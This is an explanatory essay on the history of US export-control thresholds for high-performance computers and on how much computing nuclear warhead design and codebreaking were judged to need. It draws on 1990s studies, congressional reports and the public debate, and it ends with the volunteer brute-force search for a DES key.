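# Estimating the computing needs of nuclear weapons and other military uses to set export thresholds

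## What the export thresholds were and what a computing requirement is

An export threshold for computers is the performance level above which a seller needs a government licence to ship a machine abroad. The United States has set such thresholds since the 1980s, on the grounds that certain military work, above all nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, needs fast computers, and that a country without them will do the work badly or not at all. If so, it should be possible to work out how fast a computer each task needs, and a government that wants to keep an adversary from doing that task should set its threshold just below that speed.

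The controls are older than any such measurement. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, traces them to the Export Control Act of 1949, which gave the president wide freedom to decide which goods to restrict. That same year, the United States and its allies founded CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology out of the Soviet bloc. For more than three decades, the United States had little need for a precise measure of computer speed, because it controlled nearly every computer bound for a communist country. This became impossible once factories around the world were making millions of personal computers. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of these machines, including the IBM PC-XT. From then on, the government had to distinguish ordinary computers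 from those of military interest.

Much of this history comes from *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) that the Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored. The researchers asked government users how much computing their work needed, compared the answers with the machines foreign buyers could already get, and proposed a range for the control threshold.

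Exports of the fastest computers were fairly easy to control at first. Cray Research began selling supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and for some years American firms had almost no foreign competition. According to the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), these machines were easy to track because they were large and heavy, manufacturers built them by the tens or hundreds, and buyers depended on the vendor for maintenance and upgrades, often for the life of the machine. After Japanese firms learned to build supercomputers too, the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to control exports jointly. The two governments listed the ten or so fastest computers by name and applied the controls to new models that exceeded 100 Mflops, or 100 million floating-point operations (the kind of arithmetic scientific programs use) per second. They did not publish the terms,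 and manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary.

### What officials said the controls were for

In June 1991 the White House announced a revised agreement with Japan. The press secretary's text, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (1991), describes supercomputers as a strategic concern "particularly for the development of nuclear weapons and missiles", and gives the aim as preventing the spread of such weapons. Nine months later the list was different. In his *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency* (1992), President George H. W. Bush named "cryptology, strategic defense, and submarine warfare". (Goodman and colleagues, citing this message, write "anti-submarine warfare", which is probably what the president's staff meant, since hunting submarines involves a great deal of signal processing.)

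Neither statement links a purpose to a particular computing speed. Fitzwater gave the new threshold as a definition, two paragraphs after the mention of nuclear weapons, and did not explain what a bomb designer could do with a computer above it but not with one below it.

By 1996 the aims had widened again. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), a rule from the Commerce Department's licensing office, lists three goals that President Clinton had set. The government was to match its controls to the risk that each destination posed. It was to protect national security without needlessly hindering legitimate exports, and so preserve the American computer industry. It was also to track sales worldwide to learn how foreign buyers might use fast computers for military purposes. This last goal affects how to judge the thresholds, because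 a threshold meant to gather information needs no estimate of military need and only has to cover enough sales to be informative.

### Mtops

From 1991, American rules rated computers in Mtops, millions of theoretical operations per second, using a formula called composite theoretical performance (CTP). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) sets out the calculation in three steps. The exporter first calculates a rate for each processing element from the time it takes to do one arithmetic operation. For an element that handles only whole numbers, the rate is one divided by three times the duration of an addition in microseconds, so an addition lasting a hundredth of a microsecond gives a rate of about 33. The exporter then adjusts the rate for word length, the number of bits the element handles at once, and combines all the elements into one figure. The formula's designers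 needed something simple that would fit any machine, so every input comes from the hardware specification and nobody has to run a program. As a result, two computers with the same rating can differ a good deal in how they perform real work. Goodman and colleagues thought that better software and similar means could cancel a difference of tens of percentage points between two ratings. They treat Mtops and the older Mflops as roughly equivalent, which is close enough for comparing the levels over time.

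### The levels

The table gives the main steps. The figures up to 1994 come from Goodman and colleagues, and those for 1996 come from that year's rule. The last figure comes from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) and McLoughlin and Fergusson's Congressional Research Service report, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006).

| Date | Level | What it was |
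|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 100 Mflops | Unpublished working level under the US–Japan arrangement |
| December 1988 | 160 Mflops | Proposed definition of a supercomputer |
| June 1991 | 195 Mtops | Definition of a supercomputer agreed with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops | The same definition, raised |
| January 1996 | 2,000 and 7,000 Mtops | Licence levels for Tier 3 countries: the lower for military buyers, the higher for all buyers |
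| August 2000 | 28,000 Mtops | Licence level for Tier 3 countries, with no separate military level (the rule followed in October) |

The rows describe more than one legal duty. Up to 1994, the level was the point at which a machine counted as a supercomputer, and a sale above it could require special safeguards, such as round-the-clock surveillance of the machine or audits of the jobs it ran. Exporters needed ordinary licences at much lower levels. In 1994, they needed one to send a computer above 260 Mtops to many destinations. The 1996 rule dropped the word "supercomputer" and kept only licence levels, which varied with the buyer's country.

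The 1988 threshold has the clearest origin of all these figures. The Commerce Department set it at the theoretical peak speed of a famous computer, the Cray-1, with which Cray Research had entered the market about twelve years earlier. That speed does not show how much computing a weapons designer needed, which could have been half a Cray-1 or four of them.

The 1994 figure of 1,500 Mtops came out of a negotiation in which the Clinton administration wanted 2,000 and Japan would go no higher than 1,500. That figure too is hard to interpret as the speed some military task requires, though one side or the other may have had a task in mind.

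In 1991 the National Academies subpanel complained that officials were still applying supercomputer controls at 100 Mflops, a speed that experts expected desktop machines to pass within the year. The number of sites to police would then rise from a few hundred to tens of thousands, more than any agency could handle. The subpanel asked for a threshold that rose as the technology improved, and suggested that the government consider controlling only the fastest few percent of machines, whatever their speed. Such a rule would have been easier to keep current, but it would not have measured military need, because a machine's rank among other machines has no fixed relation to what a missile designer has to compute. Four years later the subpanel's chairman, Seymour Goodman, led the Stanford study, which tried to start from the military tasks instead.

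After 2000 the levels rose even faster. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the licence level for Tier 3 countries rose to 85,000 Mtops in January 2001 and to 190,000 in early 2002. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser body of exporting states that had replaced CoCom, approved a different measure, adjusted peak performance, which counts only floating-point additions and multiplications.

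### The four tiers

The 1996 rule put every country into one of four groups. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the criteria were a country's record on weapons proliferation, its relations with the United States, and the chance that it would pass a machine on to someone else.

- **Tier 1** took in Western Europe, Turkey, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia and New Zealand. Buyers there could have any computer without a licence.
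- **Tier 2** included South America, South Korea, the Southeast Asian states, South Africa, Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. The licence level was 10,000 Mtops in 1996 and 45,000 after August 2000.
- **Tier 3** was a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. A sale to a military user, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, needed a licence above 2,000 Mtops. A sale to anyone else needed one above 7,000.
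- **Tier 4** consisted of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, to which the United States in practice allowed no computer exports.

Most of the argument about military need concerns Tier 3, which included large civilian markets that had nuclear weapons or the means to build them. Its separate thresholds, 2,000 Mtops for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones, are hard to explain by the speed a weapon requires, since a warhead calculation needs the same machine whoever owns it. They make sense only if licensing officers can tell civilian buyers from military ones and the computer stays where the seller delivered it.

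### Used, wanted and minimum

The computing that a military task "requires" can refer to the machine the task runs on now, the machine its managers would like to have, or the slowest machine on which they could still do the task usefully. Only the slowest useful machine matters for export controls, because if an adversary can do the work on a computer that anyone can buy, withholding a faster one does little more than inconvenience the adversary.

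The quantities can differ widely. Goodman and colleagues examined a project to build a shipboard infrared system for detecting fast anti-ship missiles. Its developers were working on a computer rated at 8,980 Mtops. They expected the version deployed at sea to call for about 13,000 Mtops, but thought that about 7,400 might be just enough. An export threshold of 10,000 Mtops would keep such a system out of foreign hands if it required 13,000 Mtops, but not if 7,400 were enough.

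The minimum is also the hardest of these quantities to find out. Agencies keep records of the computers they have and the ones they plan to request, but hardly anyone records the slowest machine that would have been enough. Goodman and colleagues had to ask users directly, and found that the question was contrary to how users think. Engineers and programme managers nearly always see today's computer as barely adequate. Goodman and colleagues admit that the answers may be "rather subjective". The users were also all Americans, used to plentiful hardware, and the study notes that scientists elsewhere may sometimes have found methods that need less computing. Both biases probably push the estimates up.

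The minimum computing power needed for a problem of fixed size does not rise over time, and it tends to fall as programmers find better algorithms. But engineers with faster machines take on larger problems, simulating the same thing in finer detail. The threshold in the table of levels rose more than 140-fold between 1991 and 2000, from 195 to 28,000 Mtops. A fixed set of military tasks cannot explain this increase, because their minimum requirements were flat or falling. Either officials had come to care about newer, more demanding tasks, or they had stopped trying to prevent the older ones.

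### Speed against time

A slow computer can usually do what a fast one does, given more time. A job that takes one hour at 1,500 Mtops, the 1994 threshold for a supercomputer, takes 75 hours at 20 Mtops, roughly the rating of a Sun workstation from the Gulf War period. This assumes that the workstation has enough memory to hold the problem and that the machines' actual speeds are proportional to their ratings. Waiting three days instead of an hour is inconvenient, but a weapons programme that lasts for years can absorb many such delays.

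The Stanford study describes a real case of the same trade-off. Developers of a new kind of submarine-detecting sensor ran a typical task overnight on a parallel computer of 2,000 to 4,600 Mtops. They could have used a cluster of workstations instead, with some loss of accuracy and a wait of up to two weeks, but they judged this unacceptable "by U.S. standards". A country with no better machine might well accept the two weeks. Overnight results help engineers keep their minds on one problem and try more designs, but up to this point the fast machine is a preference rather than a requirement.

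The computing a job requires can also depend on how many times a program must be run. One submarine design program in the study took 10 to 20 hours per run on a Cray rated at 21,125 Mtops, and its users had to run it at least 2,000 times. That comes to between two and five years of continuous computing. A machine of 1,500 Mtops would need at least thirty years. A patient buyer could spread the work over many slow machines, but only for those runs that do not depend on the results of earlier ones.

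A preference becomes a requirement, then, when there is a limit that waiting longer cannot overcome. The plainest such limit is a deadline. A computer tracking an incoming missile has seconds or less to produce an answer, which is useless once the missile has struck. Goodman and colleagues give codebreaking as a milder example, in which an agency may need to recover a key within 24 hours because the message is of little use later.

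Memory is a separate limit, and the calculation of 1,500 divided by 20 applies only if the problem fits in the machine's memory. The study describes simulations of turbulent water around a submarine that needed at least 128 million 64-bit words of memory, or about one gigabyte, when few computers had that much. CTP does not measure memory, so a threshold in Mtops can miss this requirement.

The space and electricity available where the computer has to work also matter. A radar aircraft or a drone can spare only a few kilowatts for computing. A roomful of networked workstations might have the same performance rating as an onboard computer, but it would not fit on board and would draw too much power, and vibration in flight could disrupt the connections between the machines.

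## How much computing nuclear weapons need

Warhead design is largely free of the hard limits just described, because the designer can wait weeks for an answer and the computer can fill a building. A slow machine might therefore be enough for the purpose that the White House put first in 1991. By 1990, a handful of sales had started an argument in Washington over whether it was enough.

### The dispute over supercomputer sales

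In the spring of 1990, some officials in the Bush administration wanted to let American firms sell supercomputers to Brazil, Israel and India. Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, attacked the plan in The Washington Post (1990). The intended buyers included the Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer, the Technion and Hebrew University in Israel, and two Indian institutes that researched rockets. Milhollin argued that the machines would speed up India's development of a hydrogen bomb and a long-range missile to carry it, and that Israel could use them to design smaller, lighter warheads.

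His best evidence concerned Israel. A 1987 study for the Pentagon found that scientists at the Soreq nuclear laboratory were "developing the kind of codes which will enable them to make hydrogen bombs", but could not yet carry out the calculations. A Technion brochure promised that a Cray would do in one month what then took eight years, which is about a hundred times faster. An eight-year wait is long enough to stop most people from starting. But the Israelis may have lacked data or people as well as a computer, and the brochure concerned a university's calculations in general rather than weapons work in particular.

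Milhollin argued that a supercomputer lets a country design more efficient warheads with fewer tests, though he conceded that a country could build a first bomb without one. He cited an Energy Department estimate that designers needed about 180 physical tests for the high-explosive part of a 1955 weapon and fewer than five by 1990. These are tests of conventional explosive, which are much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion. In *Designing the Third World Bomb* (1990), a longer version of the argument for the Wisconsin Academy Review, he added that the department had run the Manhattan Project's design through a Cray supercomputer and got the correct yield in twenty minutes. In the 1940s the designers could learn the yield only by setting off the bomb.

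According to the same article, scientists with the calculators of the 1940s would take five years to do what a Cray did in one second. At that rate, the twenty-minute run would have taken them 6,000 years. The wartime team did a much rougher calculation and then tested the weapon, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much computing the bomb required. The twenty-minute run also doesn't prove that the job needs a Cray. If the machine was a two-processor Cray Y-MP, rated at 958 Mtops in *Building on the Basics*, a 20-Mtops workstation with enough memory would finish the run in about 16 hours.

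Supporters of the sales proposed security plans under which inspectors would visit and check who had used the computer and for what. Milhollin replied that the permitted and forbidden work used the same mathematics. Embraer's engineers could compute the flow of air around a wing one day and around a missile's fins the next. India already had one Cray, but it ran only a program for forecasting the monsoon, so an auditor could easily spot any other job, whereas the new machines would serve whole university faculties. Milhollin also described a case, uncovered by a congressional investigation in 1988, in which two Israelis used a line from a technician's garage to reach a Cray at Los Alamos and work on a design for a nuclear detonation. A threshold for exported machines does not prevent that kind of remote access.

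The Commerce Department also wanted to raise the speed that defined a supercomputer, then 100 Mflops, and the manufacturers argued that workstations would soon be nearly that fast. Milhollin answered that, by the same logic, the United States should sell Atlas missiles and bomb designs from the 1950s because it now had better ones. He was right that a computer remains just as useful to a bomb designer when a faster one comes out. But a government can keep an old bomb design secret, whereas ordinary commercial computers eventually become as fast as an old supercomputer.

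### The case that computers were not the obstacle

The other side's best-known document is *Some Myths About High-Performance Computers and Their Role in the Manufacture of Nuclear Weapons*, a June 1990 report by Jack Worlton, a computing specialist. In it, Worlton argued that computers were not the limiting factor. He had already examined common beliefs about supercomputers in a 1981 lecture, *A Philosophy of Supercomputing*, at a conference sponsored by the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories. Johnston, who cites the 1990 report, also quotes Worlton's complaint about the word "supercomputer": "a word that is used to mean everything means nothing".

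Peter Zimmerman, a nuclear physicist and arms control consultant, made a similar case from the history of the American arsenal. In *It's Wise to Lift the Export Ban on Computers* (1995), he recalled that "computer" was a job title in the Manhattan Project. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, scientists' wives, members of the Women's Army Corps and local civilians did arithmetic on mechanical calculators about the size of a typewriter, and the laboratory also used IBM punched-card machines. The two wartime bomb designs that relied on these calculations both worked.

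In the early 1960s Los Alamos received IBM's Stretch, which Zimmerman called the first true supercomputer, and used it to develop compact warheads for the Minuteman missile. Stretch was less powerful than a 1987 IBM desktop computer, the kind of machine that Zimmerman said Iraq's scientists used to design their bomb. He thought that later warheads, small enough to fit ten on an MX missile and twelve on a Trident, were probably designed on machines slower than the Cray X-MP of 1988. By 1995 a home computer costing less than $2,500 could match the X-MP.

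This is good evidence that slow machines can be enough for advanced weapons. But the people who used them could also test whatever they designed, which Zimmerman's article doesn't mention. Milhollin had already made this point in The Washington Post, where he wrote that tests made up for the lack of computing power in the early days. The two men disagree less than their tone suggests. Both accept that a first bomb doesn't need a fast computer, but they disagree about whether a country that cannot buy one will be able and willing to run more tests instead.

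The Indian Institute of Science ordered a $10 million Cray, but American officials argued over safeguards for about two years, and India gave up around the turn of 1993. According to a press report reposted as *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), the machine stayed in Cray's Wisconsin factory, good only for testing spare parts, because nobody else wanted eleven-year-old technology. Meanwhile, India had built its own supercomputers. An official of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the affair "a horror story". Advocates of controls told the reporter, Johnston, that the delay had held back covert weapons work. That may be true, but to show it they would need evidence that Indian weapons designers had a calculation to run on the Cray, and Johnston reports none.

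### Why the laboratories wanted speed

The weapons laboratories always bought the fastest computer available, even if a bomb can be built without one. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories*, describes the computing tasks of weapons design as enormous and identifies two main kinds, mesh computation and Monte Carlo modelling. Both methods are common in ordinary science.

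In mesh computation, a program divides an object into small cells, calculates how conditions in each cell change over a very short time step, and repeats this until the event is over. Weather forecasters model the atmosphere in the same way. Smaller cells make the simulation more accurate but require much more computation. Halving the cell width in a two-dimensional model quadruples the number of cells and usually requires halving the time step too, so the work grows eightfold. In three dimensions, it grows sixteenfold.

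A Monte Carlo program follows many particles, each through a series of random events, and averages the results. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of particles, so an answer ten times as precise takes a hundred times as much computing.

Neither method has a natural limit on how much computing it can use. A designer with a machine a thousand times as fast can use all of it and get somewhat better results. This is largely why the computers the laboratories buy are a poor guide to the minimum requirement.

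MacKenzie concluded that the weapons laboratories were such important customers and sponsors that they helped shape the meaning of "supercomputer" as the fastest arithmetic machine that the technology of the day allows. Milhollin wrote that the supercomputer "was invented in the mid-1970s to design U.S. nuclear weapons". If MacKenzie is right, the statement that weapons laboratories use supercomputers is close to true by definition, which makes their purchases even weaker evidence of how much computing nuclear weapons need.

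A lack of adequate computers did delay one weapon, the hydrogen bomb, though there were other reasons for the delay. Los Alamos explored hydrogen bombs during and after World War II, but the United States did not test one successfully until 1952. The computers that ended this shortage were still far slower than the desktop machines of the 1990s.

### Estimates by type of programme

Three sets of American estimates date from the 1990s. Goodman and colleagues gave theirs in the 1995 Stanford study, as part of a wider method for choosing a threshold. In June 1998, more than two years after the new thresholds took effect, the Energy Department finished a study of what fast computers could do for nuclear programmes in Tier 3 countries. The General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, summarised it in *Export Controls* (1998). In 1999 a House select committee under Christopher Cox added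 its own judgement while investigating how China acquired American military technology.

| Type of work | Goodman and colleagues (1995) | Energy Department (1998) | Cox Committee (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first weapon | Below 1,500 Mtops | A personal computer is adequate | No separate figure |
| Later, improved weapons | At least 1,500 Mtops, plus test data | 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops may be of better use to India and Pakistan since their tests | 2,000 Mtops or more can be used but is not necessary |
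| Confidence in a stockpile without testing | The most powerful machines available | No figure; greatest potential effect in China | 1 million Mtops or more for three-dimensional models |

There is no real disagreement that a country can build its first nuclear weapon with little computing power. Goodman and colleagues wrote that the supposed need for enormous computing power "is not and never was true", and that export controls would not fundamentally affect whether new countries got the bomb. None of the thresholds in force in the 1990s could have stopped a country from building a first weapon, because an ordinary personal computer was already more than powerful enough. Any case for the thresholds has to rest on countries that already had nuclear weapons, or were well on the way, and wanted better ones.

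The 1,500 Mtops threshold for improved weapons is the least well supported of these figures. Goodman and colleagues offer it as a judgement, and the closest support for it is a remark that workstations of about 1,400 Mtops can run "fairly robust" weapons simulations if they do nothing else. The United States was then using the same threshold to define a supercomputer, so the existing rule may have influenced the estimate. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Zimmerman's history, in which American designers produced several generations of warheads on machines that a 1995 home computer could match. It makes more sense as the speed a newcomer would want if it hoped to manage with few tests than as a minimum requirement.

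Goodman and colleagues had concluded that nobody could control the spread of computers below 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops, so the figure of 1,500 Mtops could be exactly right and still be useless as an export threshold.

The Cox Committee distinguished two-dimensional models of a warhead, which are good enough to estimate the effect of modest changes to a tested design, from three-dimensional models, which a country would need to assess major changes or a new warhead without a test. It thought computers of 2,000 to 10,000 Mtops were useful for two-dimensional work, though it admitted that their precise value was unclear. For three-dimensional work, it put the requirement at a million Mtops or more. A million Mtops is 100 to 500 times the two-dimensional figure, which is plausible because a third dimension multiplies the number of cells in a mesh by the number along that dimension, and a few hundred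 is a modest number.

The fastest American computers to reach China by then, two machines licensed in 1998, were rated at around 10,000 Mtops. If three-dimensional simulation was the real worry, a threshold fifty times the 2,000 Mtops then in force for military buyers would still have kept them from getting any single machine powerful enough for it. But a buyer could combine several machines. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputers Central to Nuke Test Ban's Failure* pointed out in 1999 that the weapons laboratories' own new computers were essentially large collections of commercial ones working in parallel. A hundred machines of 10,000 Mtops have a combined rating of a million, though getting them to work together on one weapons program was still difficult.

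### How "could use" became "will need"

In *Helping Others Build the Bomb*, a December 1998 article in the Washington Post, Milhollin wrote that the Energy Department had found that China, India and Pakistan "will need" computers that can perform about 4 billion operations a second (4,000 Mtops) to design better bombs. The 1996 rule had allowed exports of such computers to civilian buyers in all three countries.

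GAO had described the same study differently three months earlier. It said that India and Pakistan "may now be able to make better use" of computers between 1,000 and 4,000 Mtops because of data from their underground tests in May 1998. Milhollin describes a need rather than a possible use, gives only the top of the range, applies the figure to China as well, and omits the tests, which were the reason the computers had become more useful. He also quotes the finding that fast computers would have their greatest potential impact on the Chinese programme, but leaves out the qualification that this would be so particularly under a ban on nuclear testing.

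Milhollin may have seen the study itself, and the department may have been blunter in it than in GAO's summary. But GAO quotes the study directly in places, and GAO's version fits the other estimates better. The Cox Committee had every reason to stress the danger from China, yet it wrote that 2,000 Mtops "can be used" for warhead design and is not necessary for it.

The effect of a threshold depends on whether a country needs a minimum computing speed to improve its bombs or merely finds the work easier with faster computers. If it needs 4,000 Mtops, a threshold of 3,000 (roughly what Milhollin wanted) stops it. But if improvement gets easier from 1,000 Mtops upwards, the same threshold leaves most of the benefit on open sale. India and China did not have to buy computers in this range, because they built their own in small numbers from American chips or technology. American officials told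 GAO that India's Param computers ran at about 2,000 Mtops, and GAO put China's early Galaxy and Dawning machines at about 2,500. These were slow by Western standards but within the range that the Energy Department thought useful.

Milhollin's claim in 1990 was better supported, because he said only that a supercomputer would make better warheads possible with fewer tests. The Energy Department's findings support that claim, and it is enough to justify some concern about the sales, but it doesn't establish how much computing is needed.

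### Test data

All of these estimates depend on how much a country has learned from real explosions. Goodman and colleagues called test data "more crucial" than fast computers. According to GAO, the Energy Department thought test data was even more important than the complexity of the weapon.

Computing and testing are partly substitutes. Computing took the place of experiment in the drop from 180 high-explosive tests to fewer than five, and in the Cray's calculation of a yield that the wartime designers had to measure. On this view, a country that can test freely has little need for a fast computer, but the need becomes great if it cannot test.

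Computing and test data are also complements, as each is more useful with the other. Goodman and colleagues stated that computers of the 1990s could not simulate a nuclear explosion from fundamental physics alone, and that design programs relied on empirical models, which scientists had built and corrected with measurements from tests. Without such measurements, a country cannot know whether to trust a program's results, however fast its computers are. Goodman and colleagues judged that no computer then available was likely to be enough to design an advanced weapon without test data.

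The two relationships are compatible because they apply at different stages of a weapons programme. The first tests calibrate the model. After that, the model can replace further tests, as long as the new design is close to one the country has already exploded. The simulation becomes less reliable the further a design departs from those. The Cox Committee made much the same point about checking models against past tests, and concluded that China would need much less computing if it had stolen American test data.

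This explains the Energy Department's ranking of the countries, in which the value of computing rises with the first tests and falls again after a great many. A fast computer helps an emerging nuclear state with no tests very little. It helps India and Pakistan more, because they had just acquired some data. It could help China most, because China had carried out a few dozen tests, was still modernising its warheads and had agreed to stop testing. The department expected a smaller gain for Russia, which had long testing experience.

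A threshold in Mtops cannot follow such a curve. India's computing requirement changed in May 1998 because it had set off several nuclear explosions, although neither its computers nor anyone else's had changed. The 1996 rule put India, Pakistan, China and Russia in the same tier with the same thresholds. To match the Energy Department's findings, an official would have to set a separate level for each country and revise it after every test or successful act of espionage.

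### Russia's request

Russia provided unusual evidence of its computing needs by telling the United States what it wanted to buy. In 1996 its Ministry of Atomic Energy tried to buy a Hewlett-Packard Convex computer, and IBM applied for a licence for a similar sale. According to Johnston, Russian officials said they needed the computers to keep their stockpile safe and reliable after the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty had ended testing. American critics feared that Russia would use them to design new weapons. Both sides could have been right, since the same simulations serve both purposes. The US administration refused the sales.

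In early 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that he had American computers anyway. Silicon Graphics had sold four to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main weapons laboratories, without a licence. The company said it had believed the machines were for environmental science. In *Testimony*, Milhollin (1997) told a House subcommittee that two of the machines had eight processors and two had four, and that each could reach about 4,400 Mtops with extra processors, which needed no licence. GAO later worked out that the laboratory could link the four machines into a cluster of 9,000 Mtops, or possibly 14,000.

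Mikhailov boasted that Russia's new machines were ten times as fast as anything the country had before. The Energy Department estimated a smaller gain. Milhollin objected that the department had assumed Chelyabinsk would take nearly all the Pentium computers off its designers' desks and link them together. He said some of the department's experts had put the gain at thirty to a hundred times. He also accused the department of a conflict of interest, because Silicon Graphics was a supplier to the American stockpile programme.

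The Energy Department was asking the right question in principle, because what matters for an export control is how much the American machine adds to what the buyer could manage without it, including with anything it could assemble from ordinary parts. But Milhollin was probably right about the practice. The Stanford study reviewed trials of linked workstations and found that they did poorly on several kinds of mesh calculation, and that adding machines beyond about a dozen made few programs run much faster. A hundred desktop computers therefore probably could not have done the work of a supercomputer in Chelyabinsk, even if their combined speed matched it on paper.

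The episode also casts doubt on the 1,500 Mtops line. Russia's best earlier computers ran at about 440 Mtops if Mikhailov's factor of ten is right, or at most 1,100 by Milhollin's more cautious statement that each new machine was at least four times as powerful as any earlier one. Russia had built one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals with hundreds of tests and computers no faster than that.

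Mikhailov wanted more computing power than he had, and said he hoped to buy American machines of 100,000 Mtops during 1997. These were about the state of the art, and the Stanford study suggests that a country that had stopped testing would want the fastest computer available.

### The American requirement after testing

The United States has been the largest customer of this kind. It carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992, and the Energy Department then needed another way to know that ageing warheads would still work. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes how confidence in the warheads came to be based on simulations instead of explosions. Scientists check the simulations against old test results and new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

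This took far more computing than anything in the export debate. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *50 Years of Computation* (2002) describes an early milestone, a simulation of a weapon's primary, the first stage of a hydrogen bomb. It ran for 492 hours on 1,000 processors, which would have taken a single processor about 56 years. It used 640,000 megabytes of memory, more than 600 times what the submarine turbulence problem had needed a few years before. In 2001 the laboratories simulated the second stage, and then both stages together. A later simulation of a complete weapon at Los Alamos took nearly a thousand years of computer time.

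In 2003 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, examined how much the risk to the stockpile would grow if the Energy Department delayed buying its next computers. This comes closer to asking for a minimum requirement than most official inquiries have. But the added risk is a matter of degree and has no obvious cut-off in operations per second.

The laboratories' demand for computing kept growing, and in 2023 a National Academies committee concluded that it would exceed what even El Capitan, the new computer Livermore was about to receive, could provide. El Capitan became the fastest computer in the world in November 2024, at about 1.7 quintillion operations per second. If one treats the different measures of speed as roughly equivalent, it is about ten billion times as fast as the Cray-1 and more than a million times as fast as the machine the Cox Committee thought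 necessary for three-dimensional models.

Most warheads are designs that the laboratories tested before 1992 with the computers of the time, so they have not become ten billion times harder to understand. But the laboratories' job has changed. A designer who could test needed a calculation just good enough to decide what to try next. Today's laboratories have to vouch for parts that have aged for decades, in ways that nobody has observed in an explosion, and they want very little uncertainty in the answer. The Next Platform's *Nuclear Weapons Drove Supercomputing, And May Now Drive It Into The Clouds* remarks that simulating nuclear processes is apparently harder than making a bomb, and that the difficulty of the work saved the laboratories' budgets. The laboratories both state the requirement and receive the computers, though that doesn't prove they exaggerate.

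So the American figure depends on decisions to stop testing, keep old warheads for decades, and accept very little doubt about them. Goodman and colleagues expected that other countries might use simpler safety measures that need far less computing. A country might, for example, rebuild its warheads on a fixed schedule before they age, or accept more uncertainty than American officials would. It might also resume testing.

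This makes the growth since 1992 hard to use in setting a threshold. "The most powerful machines available" meant something over 100,000 Mtops in 1995 and El Capitan, which is about 17 million times as fast, in 2024. If the threshold is based on what the American stockpile programme uses, officials have to raise it every time Livermore buys a new computer, even though the machines this frees from control are no less useful to a foreign weapons designer than they were the year before. If it is based instead on the least computing with which a country has built advanced warheads, it will be roughly the speed of IBM's Stretch, and governments can no longer control machines that slow. The more recent American effort to keep advanced chips out of China's weapons laboratories faces the same difficulty.

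## How much computing codebreaking needs

Codebreaking was the other traditional reason for controlling fast computers, and its computing needs can be calculated more exactly than those of warhead design. A cipher scrambles a message according to a key, which for a computer is a string of bits. Cryptanalysis means reading the message without having the key. The crudest method, brute-force search, tries one key after another until the scrambled text becomes readable. The number of possible keys and the number a machine can test each second determine how long the search will take.

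The result is hard to turn into an export threshold, though, because it is a total amount of work, not a speed that any one machine has to reach. Each key can be tested independently, so two computers can each take half the keys without communicating. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, a 1996 paper by Blaze, Diffie and five other cryptographers and computer scientists, pointed out that an attacker can divide such a search indefinitely. Twice as much hardware finds the key in half the time, at the same cost per key. A warhead simulation is harder to divide because each cell of the mesh needs values from its neighbours at every time step, so slow links between machines hold up the whole calculation.

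### The 1995 judgement

*Building on the Basics* relied on this property to conclude that cryptology could no longer justify an export control regime or define a threshold, and it gave no Mtops figure for codebreaking. Goodman and colleagues accepted that computing power had been critical to codebreaking during the Cold War, but they thought that by 1995 a country with networked workstations could do a good deal, at least if its aims were as narrow as reading one cipher system of one foreign country.

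Their argument supports a somewhat weaker conclusion than the one they drew. In the body of the study they wrote that "some" codebreaking programs split easily among separate machines, and that this removed "many" applications as a reason for controls. Their summary judgement leaves out both qualifiers. They discussed brute-force search, which they considered a common use of computers in codebreaking and the most demanding one, but said little about other methods. Governments keep most of those methods secret, so an outsider could not easily have said more.

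In 1999 the Cox Committee instead emphasized that codebreaking demands fast processing and the handling of large amounts of data. It noted that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, used some of the fastest computers available. But it conceded, in almost the same words as the Stanford study, that a country could achieve significant results with ordinary workstations. Like the weapons laboratories' purchases, the NSA's are weak evidence of a minimum requirement, because an agency that attacks the ciphers of many countries at once can use any amount of computing.

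The Cox Committee also found that the NSA, once active in reviewing computer exports, began to withdraw from this work around 1993 and had left the debate entirely by 1995. The agency said it withdrew out of concern for the health of the American computer industry. This may well have been sincere, since the NSA bought its own machines from that industry, so the withdrawal does not necessarily mean that the agency had stopped believing in the controls.

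### Three searches for a DES key

The public argument centred on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified communications. IBM designed it and the NSA modified it. Its keys are 56 bits long, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 7.2 × 10^16. On average, an attacker has to try half of them to find the right one.

In January 1997 the security company RSA offered $10,000 to anyone who could find a DES key. Curtin and Dolske (1998), in *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace*, describe how they and a colleague, Rocke Verser, organised volunteers over the internet to search for the key using their computers' idle time. A 200-megahertz Pentium, a good home computer at the time, could test about a million keys a second, so one alone would have needed more than 1,100 years on average. At the peak, about 14,000 machines took part in a single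 day and together tested just under 7 billion keys a second. The volunteers found the key in about three months.

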